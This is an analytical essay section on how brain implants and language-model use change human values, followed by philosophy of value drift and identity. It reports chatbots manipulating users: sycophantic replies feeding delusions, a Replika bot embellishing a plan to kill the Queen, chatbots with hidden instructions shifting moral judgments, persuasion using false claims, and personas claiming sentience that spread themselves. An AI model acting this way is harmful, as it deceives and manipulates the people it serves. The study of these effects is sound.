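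It is harder to say whether the words are the user's own when a language model drafts whole replies, like the one Brad Smith uses with his Neuralink implant. The user may have had only a vague idea of what to say, with no intended sentence to compare with the draft. One sensible view is that the words belong to whoever approves them. A patient who knowingly sends a suggested reply is responsible for it, just as a politician is responsible for a speech that someone else wrote.

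But responsibility for a sentence doesn't make it good evidence of what the person thinks. A politician can easily send a speech back for changes, but revising is harder for someone who writes slowly. Suppose a paralysed woman writes ten words a minute and wants to send a 40-word reply. Writing it herself takes four minutes, while accepting a draft takes perhaps five seconds. She may accept one that is warmer or more decisive than she feels, because the difference isn't worth four minutes of writing. Her friends' impression of her would then come partly from the language model. Her own might too, if she relied on old messages to remember what she had thought.

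Users may also stop noticing which part comes from the machine. For *Consent in flux*, published in June 2026, Kögel and colleagues interviewed nine users of brain-computer interfaces. One said a robotic arm "became my arm" on about the second day of training. Another got cross with himself when the system produced a wrong command, because he assumed he hadn't concentrated properly. Someone who felt the same way about a speech implant might mistake the model's choice of words for their own. Too few people have speech implants so far to show whether users' opinions move towards the drafts they accept.

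### What applies to deeper hybrids

The patients' cases are most relevant to the argument that merging could upset a balance between parts of the brain. A stimulator is crude and sends pulses into only a small region, yet Mr. B.'s taste and the Dutch patient's judgment seem to have depended on whether it was on, or how strongly. Changing the strength of signals in the brain can therefore change what someone wants. An exocortex could have wider effects because it would exchange signals with much more of the brain, though engineers might design it to disturb the brain less than a stimulator's identical pulses do.

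These cases provide almost no evidence about a machine half with aims of its own, because an open-loop stimulator has no aims and a closed-loop one has only the target its makers chose. Even a simple target could cause trouble if it concerned mood. A device that suppressed a brain pattern associated with sadness might keep working at a funeral, and the patient would feel less grief than they thought the death deserved. That would be a mild form of the mismatch people fear from a trained AI system, which would have many more preferences and much less obvious ones.

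Because these findings come from patients, they may overstate or understate how implants would affect healthy people. A brain with Parkinson's disease may be easier to disturb than a healthy one, but relief from symptoms can also hide a loss or make it seem worth accepting. Healthy volunteers like Warwick are rare, and his implant was in his arm, not his brain.

Doctors also watch patients for side effects and can adjust or switch off the device, which has probably prevented many lasting changes. A hybrid would need similar oversight, but this would be harder to provide once the machine did part of the thinking. Mr. B.'s old taste in music could return because the brain that had supported it still worked. If an exocortex had taken over someone's memories and decisions for years, switching it off might not bring back the earlier person, and doctors could no longer use the off switch to find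 out what that person would have wanted.

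## How thinking with language models changes judgment and values

Brain implants have changed what a few patients want, but hundreds of millions of people now do part of their thinking with a language model. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at about 900 million. Using a language model is the loosest way to couple a person with a machine, and the only one researchers can test on large numbers of healthy people.

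### Learning a machine's bias

People can pick up a machine's errors and then make them unprompted. Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, which reports experiments with 1,401 participants. In one task, people saw twelve faces for half a second and judged whether they were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. A first group of 50 people answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a slight bias. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it labeled sets "more sad" 65% of the time.

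The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. When the researchers gave it correct answers with a 3% tilt towards "sad", its own bias stayed at 3%. When they gave it random answers with the same tilt, its output was "more sad" every time, because when the faces are no help in predicting the right answer, the best guess is always the slightly more common one.

Another 50 people then worked with this network. On each trial they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could change their own. They switched on about a third of the trials where it disagreed with them. More importantly, their first answers changed, even though they gave these before seeing the network's answer for that set of faces. "More sad" rose from 49.9% of first answers at the start to 56.3% while they worked with the network, and reached 61.4% in the last block of trials. By then they had moved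 about three-quarters of the way from their starting rate to the network's rate.

People who saw answers from other humans instead did not learn a bias. That comparison overstates the difference between machine and human influence, because the human partners said "more sad" only about 55% of the time and so had less bias to pass on. Among people who saw the network's answers but thought they came from a person, the share of "more sad" answers rose from 50.5% in the first block to 55.3% in the last. Among people who saw human answers labelled "AI", it rose from 49.0% to 54.6%. The label alone seems to have made people learn a human bias that they otherwise ignored, so part of the machine's influence came from its reputation.

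The same researchers found a similar effect with a commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photographs of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. After looking at these pictures, participants picked a white man from six faces as the probable financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. The choices of a control group that looked at abstract patterns didn't change.

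This influence can also help. In a task about moving dots, people who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate in their independent estimates. But they believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although both had influenced them equally. People who misjudge how much an algorithm influences them can't easily learn from an accurate one while resisting a biased one. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the learned bias lasts.

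### Persuasion

Early work on how language models affect opinions used writing assistants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues had people write about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model set up to favour one side. Both the writing and the opinions people reported afterwards leaned towards that side. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), Rahman, Sadek and Desai cite later research in which most participants didn't notice this influence and warnings didn't reduce it. Suggestions from an interactive assistant also changed opinions more than the same suggestions presented as fixed text, which suggests that the interaction itself matters.

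Language models have since become better persuaders than skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people or AI systems tried to persuade 6,923 participants. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about something neutral, conversations with members of the public moved ratings by 4.7 points, those with elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3 points, and those with AI systems by about 13.

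Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap, but the AI stayed ahead. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the AI was limited to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and across the experiments, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

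A person's slow output limits what they can tell a machine, but the AI's advantage here came from how much information it could give the person. No one has tested whether a tighter coupling that delivered claims faster than people can read would increase that advantage or just overwhelm them.

Most of the persuasion wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, and 2,782 of them gave new ratings. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of the original. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

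### From opinions to values

A person's opinion about one thing can change while the values that guide their opinions about many things stay the same. For example, someone who learns that a planned dam would flood a village may turn against the dam while caring about villagers and cheap electricity as much as before. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI systems in their experiments to persuade people by giving information, so even a large change of opinion may have involved no change in values.

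Teng and colleagues asked 53 people, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral the acts in various scenarios were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The participants then discussed some of the scenarios with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their ratings. It argued for leniency if someone's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Harsh ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation and 6.8 two weeks later. Mild ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings barely changed for scenarios that people discussed with a neutral chatbot.

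The rule for choosing the direction of the chatbot's arguments weakens the design. A person who gives an unusually harsh rating one day will tend to give a less extreme one later, whatever happens in between, and this drift is in the same direction as the chatbot's arguments. The neutral scenarios are a poor check on it because their ratings started near the middle of the scale. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this explanation out, but choosing the direction at random would have been more convincing. They also describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, although the difference between the two later ratings could easily be due to chance.

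Even if the chatbot caused the whole change in participants' judgments, it may not have changed their values. A person might become more forgiving of the manager because the conversation suggested excuses for him, and still care just as much about fairness. The paper's title refers to moral values, but the participants judged particular cases.

Rahman and colleagues came closer to measuring values themselves. They asked 200 American adults to advise people in real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner prefers the present one. After each dilemma, participants filled in part of a standard questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values, rating how much they resembled various described people on a scale from 1 to 6. The main score was

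F = (4O + 3E) / 7 − (5C + 5T) / 10,

where O is openness to change, E is self-enhancement (success and power), C is conservation (security, tradition and conformity), and T is self-transcendence (care for others and for nature). The researchers first subtracted each person's average rating, so that the score shows priorities and isn't affected by a habit of giving high marks. A higher F means more weight on personal interests relative to relations with others.

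All 200 participants considered three dilemmas. For the second, 150 of them had a discussion of up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary. The chatbots had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. Even so, chatbot users shifted towards personal interests by 0.31 to 0.43 points relative to the readers, mainly by giving more weight to success and power. After the third dilemma, which everyone considered without AI, the difference was close to zero.

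The experiment had no group that discussed the dilemma with a person. A ten-minute chat with a sensible friend might have had the same effect, so the shift may come from conversation in general. All three chatbots moved people in the same direction, perhaps because the models share a tendency, such as writing more about careers than about relationships, but an effect of conversation in general would explain this equally well.

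Schwartz's theory also allows for such a shift without a lasting change in the person. People's overall ranking of values usually changes over years, while the values active in a given decision vary with the situation. A shift that disappears by the next task is therefore weak evidence of value drift. But the active values are the ones that influence the decision. Someone who talks to a chatbot before every important choice could make all of them with slightly shifted priorities, yet show no change on a values questionnaire taken when not using one.

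### Reliance and lost skills

People only use AI this constantly if they want to keep asking, and flattery seems to encourage them. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, in which flattering replies made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a quarrel, and increased their trust in the AI and their dependence on it. Willingness to apologise to a friend is closer to a value than an opinion about a dam is, though people may also become less willing to apologise because they now believe the friend was at fault.

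Some effects persist when people make decisions alone. Rahman and colleagues mention research in which people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the confidence an AI adviser expressed, and stayed there when they continued without the adviser.

The case for a general loss of mental skills is weaker. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (Gesnot, 2025) discusses "AI-induced cognitive atrophy", a possible decline in critical thinking and creativity, but naming the decline doesn't show that it has happened. The dot experiment points the other way, since people got better at the task, though they had to give their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's. Someone who asks the AI first gets much less practice.

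Losing a skill need not affect a person's values. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The loss matters more if the person needs the skill to work out what they care about. Someone who always asks an AI whether to forgive a friend might get worse at noticing whether they still want the friendship.

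### Delusions and "dyads"

A few people have had a serious loss of contact with reality while having long conversations with a chatbot. *Hallucinating with AI* discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. For the previous month, he had been talking to "Sarai", his girlfriend on the chatbot app Replika. Doctors judged that he was psychotic when he was arrested. The delusions were his own, but Sarai's replies affirmed and embellished them and helped him refine his plan.

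In other cases, the chatbot argued against the evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who was discussing whether the AI was sentient and cited articles and other people's accounts as evidence that it wasn't. The chatbot dismissed this evidence, then persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others were trying to suppress.

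*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a formal model in which a sycophantic chatbot, one that tells users what they want to hear, can lead even a rational user into delusion while stating only true facts, by selecting those that support the user's belief. For example, suppose someone gives a strange theory a 10% chance of being true, and the chatbot mentions seven facts, each twice as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. If the user takes these facts for a fair sample, the odds go from 1 to 9 against the theory to 128 to 9 in favour, a probability of about 93%. Seven equally strong facts against the theory would have cancelled them out, but the user never heard them.

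Some users and chatbots present themselves as a pair. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) studied such pairs by looking through hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. Many pairs call their relationship a "dyad". According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, they often sign posts with a joint name, a row of emoji and a grand title. Some users paste the AI's words into replies to others doing the same, so two chatbots converse through two humans. One user joked that they were "being used as copy and paste bots."

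In about 30% of Lopez's cases, the pair took up a project. Common projects included writing "seeds", which spread this behaviour to other chatbots, and "spores", which store enough information about a persona to bring it back later. These pairs come unusually close to a hybrid mind in the working sense. The persona needs the user to post anything, the user wouldn't have written the posts alone, and they decide together what to do next.

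Lopez compares the personas to parasites, which implies that users end up serving something other than their own interests. A commenter on her post offered a less strange explanation, which is that users may think they are helping someone in trouble, because the personas claim to be sentient and deserving of rights. On that view, users are acting out of ordinary kindness and a false belief about chatbots, and their values haven't changed.

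*Persona Parasitology* examines what the comparison with parasites would predict. One prediction might be that the personas best at spreading become the most common even if their users don't benefit. If personas spread mainly because of misguided altruism, users should lose interest once they stop believing the persona is conscious. Both explanations could be true, since appealing to kindness may be a very good way for a persona to spread.

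### How often it happens

Collections of cases can't establish how common these problems are. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 reports of delusions linked to chatbots, and people have linked at least 14 deaths to serious cases. But if 1 in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users became psychotic in a given year for reasons unrelated to chatbots, that would be 90,000 people, many of whom would have been talking to a chatbot at the time. The reports therefore can't show that chatbots raise the overall rate, or that the problem is rare, since most people who become deluded never contact such a project. Lopez's 30% has the same limitation because it describes only people who posted in public and whom she found.

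Sharma and colleagues had a much better denominator, 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic or with other research groups. They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. A language model rated every relevant conversation from "none" to "severe".

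About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example when a chatbot confirmed a user's belief in a government plot. Fewer conversations, but still more than 1 in 10,000, had severe potential to distort value judgments, in which a user systematically hands moral judgment to the AI. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

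The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users regretted sending a partner or relative a message the AI had drafted, making remarks such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no distorted value judgments in 1.5 million conversations, so the true rate of cases this method can detect is probably below 1 in 500,000.

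That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the method relies heavily on users expressing regret in the same conversation. It would miss anyone who had adopted the AI's values and was happy with them. In a second sample, of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the method flagged some apparent cases of distortion. Users rated these well below average, but they rated conversations with only the potential for distortion above average. People seem to enjoy letting the AI judge for them until they notice that a judgment was wrong.

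The rates are also per conversation and can't be turned into rates per person. If severe belief distortion occurred in conversations at random, someone who had 500 of them in a year would have about a one in three chance of experiencing it at least once. If a few vulnerable people accounted for nearly all the cases, almost everyone else would have no risk. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell which of these is closer to the truth.

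The ratings are rough. Over 95% of the language model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but there are only four levels, and random ratings would be that close about 62% of the time if the human ratings were evenly spread. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the potential for distortion became more common in conversations that users had rated. The researchers don't know whether Claude changed, its users changed, or different people started leaving ratings.

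### Single conversations and years of use

The experiments were all much shorter than the habit of thinking with language models that they are supposed to explain. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up as much as ten months later, but most people had changed their minds in a single session. Teng and colleagues followed up after two weeks, and Rahman and colleagues tracked values only until the next task.

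What repeated conversations would do depends on how much of each shift survives until the next one. If every conversation adds a shift s and a fraction r remains when the next begins, the total just after a conversation approaches

s / (1 − r).

Suppose s is 0.4 points, roughly what Rahman and colleagues found. If none of the shift survives to the next conversation, the total never exceeds 0.4 points, however many conversations there are. If half survives each time, the total approaches 0.8 points, and if four-fifths survives, it approaches 2 points, a very large shift on a six-point scale. Their result after the third dilemma suggests that very little survives one conversation, but people may retain more when they hear the same emphasis every day. They may also get used to it and stop responding.

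The participants weren't typical users either. Most were paid volunteers who had agreed to discuss whatever topic the researchers chose, whereas people can normally change the subject or close the window. That would make the experiments overstate the influence. But many users trust an assistant they have relied on for years more than an unfamiliar chatbot in a survey, which would make the experiments understate it. Comparing heavy users with light users doesn't reliably measure the influence, because lonely or anxious people may turn to chatbots more in the first place.

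### More alike or more alien

If language models change how people think, the most obvious prediction is that people will become more alike, because millions consult the same few systems. Studies of writing offer some evidence for this. Gesnot describes a 2024 study by Doshi and a colleague in which stories written with AI help were individually more creative but more similar to each other. He also cites a 2025 study in which Indian authors who used suggestions from a Western language model wrote in a more Western style. Rahman and colleagues add that commercial models tend to reflect the values of Western, educated and rich populations, even in other languages.

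There is much less evidence that language models make people's values more uniform. Rahman and colleagues found that people moved in a common direction, but they detected no convergence in values or in the advice people wrote. If everyone shifts by the same amount, the differences between them stay the same. People become more alike only if those furthest from the model's position move the most. With 50 people in each group, though, the study could have missed moderate convergence.

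The same themes keep coming up even in delusions, which take people far from what their families and friends believe. These themes include sentient AI, revolutionary theories of physics or mathematics, and special powers. Sharma and colleagues found many users who believed they were prophets or the targets of a conspiracy. These users' beliefs had become less like their neighbours' and more like each other's, and people held such beliefs long before chatbots existed.

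The evidence so far therefore points more to a modest loss of variety than to alien values. But this may be because today's models learned mainly from human writing, so a person who drifts towards one stays well within the human range. If companies trained future models less on human writing and more on succeeding at tasks, the models' priorities could move away from anything people recognise. Their users would then drift in that direction too, and because they would all drift together, they wouldn't seem strange to each other.

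## When a change of values is a loss and when it is growth

Crowds in many European cities once watched public executions for entertainment. Their descendants find this horrifying, and hardly anyone thinks the change was a loss. So if a hybrid's values differ from those its human half started with, that alone doesn't show anything has gone wrong.

It helps to ask how a change of values came about. Value drift is a change that nobody chose. A violinist takes an office job to pay the rent, and ten years later she cares a lot about promotion and hardly at all about music. Corruption changes someone's values by damaging or bypassing their judgment. A man who started betting for fun may come to want the next bet more than his daughter's company. Learning changes values in response to something the person has found out. A student who had never thought about pigs works on a farm for a summer and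 begins to care, for the pigs' own sake, how they live. Chosen change is deliberate, as when a man tired of envying his brother spends years training himself to enjoy his brother's successes.

How a change in values happened is only a rough guide to whether it was good. Many people become kinder as they get older without trying to, and a person can deliberately train himself to feel no pity.

The hardest line to draw is between learning and corruption. One imperfect test is whether the same process could have instilled any other values equally well. A chatbot that can make people harsher or more lenient, depending on its instructions, isn't teaching them much about right and wrong. But as Joe Carlsmith points out, children come to love whichever family and home town they happen to have, and few people would call that corruption.

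Another possible test is whether the person endorses the change. This lets them judge it for themselves, but they may judge it differently before and after it happens.

### Approval beforehand

Doctors ask for a patient's approval before they operate, and the same rule would stop a company from changing its customers' desires overnight without their approval. But people can approve of a change because they misunderstand it. They can also accept a change without approving of the desires it brings, as the Dutch patient may have done when he chose stimulation and mania.

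People also refuse changes they would later have welcomed. In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) suggests that if our ancestors had been better at predicting the future, they might have prevented changes that now seem beneficial, such as the weakening of many sexual taboos.

Some changes are impossible to imagine in advance. The philosopher L. A. Paul gives an example in her essay *Vampires and life decisions*. Someone gets a single chance to become a vampire, painlessly and permanently. Vampires are strong, elegant and immortal, and they drink the blood of humanely farmed animals. The person's friends have all accepted, and they say their lives now have a purpose they never had before, but that a human couldn't understand it.

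Paul calls an experience like becoming a vampire transformative because it teaches people something they can't learn in any other way and also changes their core preferences. The person can't work out beforehand what life as a vampire would be like. Even if they could, they would have to decide whether to judge it by their human preferences or by the ones they would have afterwards. Paul concludes that nobody can rationally accept or refuse the offer on the basis of what it would be like. She thinks having a first child presents the same problem, and suggests that people choose based on whether they want to discover who they will become.

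This advice is less helpful for a merger, because curiosity about one's future self is a reason to accept almost any transformation, even a terrible one.

Paul's argument is about people who choose by how their new life would feel. Even without knowing how it would feel, someone deciding whether to become a vampire could ask whether vampires keep their promises, still visit their mothers, and stick to animal blood when nobody is watching. Choices reflect values, so the answers would be useful evidence about a vampire's values, and observing hybrids would provide the same kind of evidence about theirs. But the first people to merge would have no earlier hybrids to observe.

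### Approval afterwards

In the vampire thought experiment, everyone who becomes a vampire is glad they did, but they are judging by vampire values. A process that can give someone new values can usually make them approve of the process too. Their approval therefore doesn't show that the change was growth, because brainwashing that worked well enough would also produce it.

Later approval might be only weak evidence that a change of values was good, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose half of all mergers improve people's values and half make them worse. Of those whose values improved, 95% are glad they merged. So are 90% of those whose values got worse, because they now judge by the worse values. The rest regret merging. Learning that someone is glad then raises the chance that the change was good from 50% to only about 51%. Regret is stronger evidence, since learning that someone regrets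 merging raises the chance that the change was bad from 50% to about 67%.

A person's approval of a change in their values is better evidence of growth if they can still appreciate what they gave up. A woman who has left a strict religion may still describe the comfort it gave her and say she sometimes misses it. A hybrid that remembered having friends but could no longer see why they had mattered would struggle to compare its life before and after the change.

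Requiring a person's approval both before and after a change would rule out brainwashing they had refused. It would still allow a merger they accepted because of a misleading advertisement, if the merger then made them content with the result.

### Approval by an idealised self

Some philosophers hold that what is valuable for a person is whatever they would value if they had all the facts and thought about them clearly. This view explains ordinary mistakes. For example, a man who leaves his savings to a fraudulent charity is wrong by his own standards, because he would have chosen differently if he had known about the fraud.

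Carlsmith finds this view attractive but thinks it can't provide the authority people want from it. If a robot had its goal written down in one place, engineers could give it more knowledge without changing the goal. A person's beliefs, habits and desires are tangled together, so there is no separate set of values to hold fixed while everything else improves. Different ways of improving the person, or even reading the same books in a different order, might produce different values.

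Having all the facts would also take an enormous mind. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its favourite world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors in complicated patterns. It says these patterns are a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. It tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a dreadful mistake, but it can't explain why in terms he understands. He doesn't know whether it has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong.

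This is awkward for anyone who wants to apply the standard to hybrids, because the idealised self is itself an alien mind, and it was supposed to judge whether another alien mind had stayed true to the person it came from.

Someone also has to choose the method of idealising. If people choose it as they are now, they may build their present mistakes into it. If their idealised selves choose it, the argument is circular, and a brainwashed self could endorse the method that produced it just as sincerely.

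The standard can still rule some things out, because different idealised versions of a person might disagree about a lot and nearly all agree that torturing cats would be a mistake. Carlsmith thinks that where they disagree, the person has to decide which to trust, and that these decisions partly create the person's values. A cautious person might trust only a slightly wiser version of themselves, and let that version choose the next small improvement.

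### Twenty small steps

Small improvements can add up to a change that a person would never have accepted all at once, as in Sotala's example of people who edit their own desires. Suppose someone's values can be placed on a scale, and at every stage they accept any change of up to 10 units from their current values. Each upgrade moves them 5 units, so they approve every one. After 20 upgrades, they are 100 units from where they started, ten times the largest change they would accept at once. If they had seen at the beginning where each upgrade would leave them, they would have objected to the third, which ends 15 units away.

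The total is this large because every step goes in the same direction. If the steps went in random directions, the typical distance after 20 of them would be

5 × √20 ≈ 22 units,

which is still more than twice the limit. A steady influence, such as competition or a machine that keeps ranking the person's options in the same way, would bring the total closer to 100.

The limit might also change. In *Sliders*, the philosopher Pete Mandik tells a story about people whose brain implants let them adjust their moods and traits on a scale from 1 to 100. At first, they make modest changes, such as raising their courage before asking for a pay rise. Later users want more extreme experiences, and they turn down any revulsion or remorse that gets in the way. Some of them become murderers. The story shows how one adjustment can remove the feeling that would have made someone refuse the next, though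 it isn't evidence of what real people would do.

Suppose the limit starts at 10 units and grows by a tenth after each upgrade, and each upgrade moves the person by half the current limit. The person still approves every step, but after 20 upgrades they have moved about 286 units.

If the person at the start of these changes could meet the person at the end, they would reject what they had become. That doesn't prove the later values are worse, because the later person would find the earlier values just as foreign and refuse to go back. Similarly, a six-year-old might be dismayed to learn that she will one day prefer conversation to climbing trees, but her parents wouldn't see that as a reason to stop her growing up.

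The rejection does prove that the first person never approved the whole change. Someone who agrees to twenty separate moves of 5 units hasn't thereby agreed to a move of 100. A company that sold the upgrades couldn't fairly claim its customer consented to the result unless the customer understood at the start how far the series might go.

How much the first person's objection proves depends on their reasons. If they object because of a factual mistake, and the last person can show them the mistake, the objection loses its force. But if they object that the last person no longer cares about suffering, and the only answer is that a few more upgrades would stop them from minding, that answer predicts they would change their mind without giving them a reason to. Many cases would be less clear, because some good things are hard to explain to people who have never had them. Making this comparison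 requires a record of the person's values from before the first upgrade.

### Agar's case against radical enhancement

In *Humanity's End*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar wants people to stop long before the end of such a series. He opposes radical enhancement, which *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010) defines as raising human abilities far beyond what is currently possible. He accepts moderate enhancement, which keeps people within or close to the present human range. Most deep mergers with an AI system would count as radical enhancement.

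The part of his argument that concerns values, which Blackford examines, goes roughly like this:

1. Some experiences and ways of living are valuable for humans but might have no value for members of another species.
2. Humans should judge enhancements by human standards.
3. Radical enhancement would change how people evaluate their lives, so that things they had rightly treasured could come to matter much less to them.
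4. By human standards this is a loss, even if the enhanced people are later glad of it.

Martha Nussbaum has claimed that a human cannot choose to become nonhuman. In *Technological Transcendence*, Blake explains her reasoning with the example of a brave and loyal person who considers becoming a cyborg. Bravery and loyalty might not be virtues for the cyborg, and nothing in the person's present life would give that future life any meaning. Blake answers with Richard Volkman's argument that humans by nature try to exceed their limits and can therefore have a human reason to become something else. That seems right, but a general wish to exceed one's limits doesn't show that any particular nonhuman life would be worth choosing.

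Blackford similarly doubts that human values include a wish to remain human. People disagree about a great deal, and many resent ageing and other human limits. Most people also don't want their values to stay fixed. Children generally want to become adults, even though they sense that adults have different priorities. Adults train as doctors or learn about classical music partly to care about new things. Societies have also given up old values and been glad of it.

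The economist Robin Hanson has made a related complaint that people who worry about AI want too much control over the values of the future. Carlsmith finds parts of this complaint implausible but thinks it points to a real problem.

The comparison with children has an important weakness. A child grows into an adult, and there are already billions of adults, including those who guide her and were once children themselves. Blackford recognises this and borrows Agnes Callard's distinction between aspiring to a role one can observe in others and setting off on an adventure, as a young American might travel to Europe to "find herself". Radical enhancement would be an adventure because nobody has done it yet, so he recommends moderate enhancement first, with pauses to take stock. The pauses would help only if people compared themselves with how they were at the beginning as well as at the previous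 pause.

The comparison with societies has a different weakness, since the people who approve of past changes are the ones those changes produced. But sometimes there is better evidence than their approval. The end of slavery was growth partly because it answered an objection that enslaved people had been making long before most slaveholders' descendants agreed with it. A hybrid could point to the same kind of evidence if its new values led it to take seriously people it had previously ignored.

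### Whether the same person survives

Whether a person survives a merger is a separate question from what values the resulting mind has. Someone can survive with terrible values, as the gambler does, and an exact copy could share a person's values without being that person. If a person didn't survive the merger, they wouldn't get to enjoy the new abilities, however admirable the resulting mind was.

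In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines silicon circuits replacing 1% of a man's brain each month for 100 months. Changing 1% of a brain doesn't seem to turn someone into a different person. If the man is still the same person after each replacement, he must be the same person at the end. Anyone who disagrees seems to have to say that one particular replacement killed him, and to accept that replacing a single neuron can kill, since the replacements could be that small.

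Critics can reply that the argument resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which taking away one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap being a heap, but eventually no heap is left. Survival might likewise come in degrees, and the man might gradually die without any single replacement killing him. Chalmers answers that ordinary brains also replace their matter over the years, so the same reasoning would suggest that everyone is gradually dying in this way. He is reasonably confident that the man survives, but much less sure that a person would survive having their brain destroyed and copied all at once.

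This case is easier than a merger because every new part does what the old part did and the man's values stay the same. An exocortex would add parts that do something new. Chalmers thinks a person could also survive gradual enhancement, even if they ended up with a completely different mental organisation, as long as each stage was psychologically continuous enough with the one before. Someone who had moved 100 units in small steps might well pass this test, and they would then be the original person with very different values.

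In *Artificial You* (2019), Susan Schneider doubts that the being left after a merger with AI would be the same person. If she is right, someone who hoped to become superintelligent might instead be replaced by a different superintelligent being.

Philosophers disagree about much simpler cases. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey in which 931 philosophers were asked about a machine that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. About 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% that the person dies.

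Parfit thought that what matters is how strongly a later person is connected to an earlier one, through such things as memories, intentions and character, rather than whether they are the same person. Suppose surgeons put the two halves of someone's brain into two different bodies, and both resulting people remember the original's life. They can't both be the original, because they are two people. But it would be strange for the original to dread this as much as death.

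The psychological connections between earlier and later stages of a person can weaken even when every stage closely resembles the one before. If each of 20 upgrades preserved 95% of the remaining connections, about 36% would be left at the end. On Parfit's view, the original person would then have less reason to care about the final person's future as their own, whether or not they counted as the same person. Values are among these connections, so a large enough change in values would be part of what the original person had lost.

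### Bad for the person, for others, or impartially

Agar warns of losses for enhanced people and of harm to others. He argues that the most dramatic ways of raising intelligence could kill the person who tries them, and that a greatly extended life could lack some very valuable experiences. He also warns that enhanced people might tyrannise everyone else, even if they were delighted with their new lives.

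Suppose a nurse merges with an AI system and comes to care much less about her husband and children and much more about preventing malaria. She is happy, and her work saves thousands of lives. By her old values, she has lost what mattered most to her, but by her new ones she is better off. Her family has lost a great deal either way. By a standard that counts every life equally, the change is probably good, although someone who believes that parents have special duties to their children might disagree.

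The answers can also differ in the opposite way. If a retired man with no close family merged with an AI and lost interest in everything except arranging his stamps, he might lose most of what made his life good, but hardly anyone else would be worse off.

People who want an impartial standard have to say where it gets its authority. Ted Chu, in *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* (2014), holds that humanity's purpose is to create new kinds of beings that will carry evolution further, and that happiness and peace matter only as means to that end. By that standard, replacing human values with alien ones could be progress even if every human hated the result. Blackford replies that it is unclear whether any such cosmic purpose exists, or why anyone should serve it if it fulfils none of their own deep desires or values. A more modest standard, which gives equal weight to everyone's suffering,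 wouldn't need a cosmic purpose, but people would still have to choose to adopt it, and a mind with alien values might refuse.

Harm to other people is usually the easiest of these to establish. A hybrid's family and neighbours can say how it treats them without settling whether it is still the same person or what its idealised self would think. Blackford assumes we all value the social bonds that rest on people's empathy for one another, and thinks enhancement should at least not undermine them. A hybrid could reasonably say its new taste in music was its own business, but its neighbours would have good reason to object if it stopped caring what happened to them.

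## How divergence could be measured and anticipated

Showing that a hybrid has stopped caring about its neighbours requires a record of how much it cared before. A good assessment would therefore begin well before the merger and continue after any disconnection. Nobody has carried one out on a deeply merged mind, because no such mind exists. Doctors, psychologists and AI companies already take most of the steps, though rarely to track values.

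### An assessment in stages

The assessors would start by recording the person's abilities, values and close relationships. Clinical trials routinely measure patients' symptoms before treatment, but they seldom record in detail what patients care about. Scharfenort and colleagues had to ask people with implants and their relatives to recall what the patients used to be like. A baseline for a merger should include tests on several different days, real choices, interviews with family and friends, and the person's own account of which changes they would consider a loss. An independent body should keep this record, since both the hybrid and the device's maker might later have reasons to revise it.

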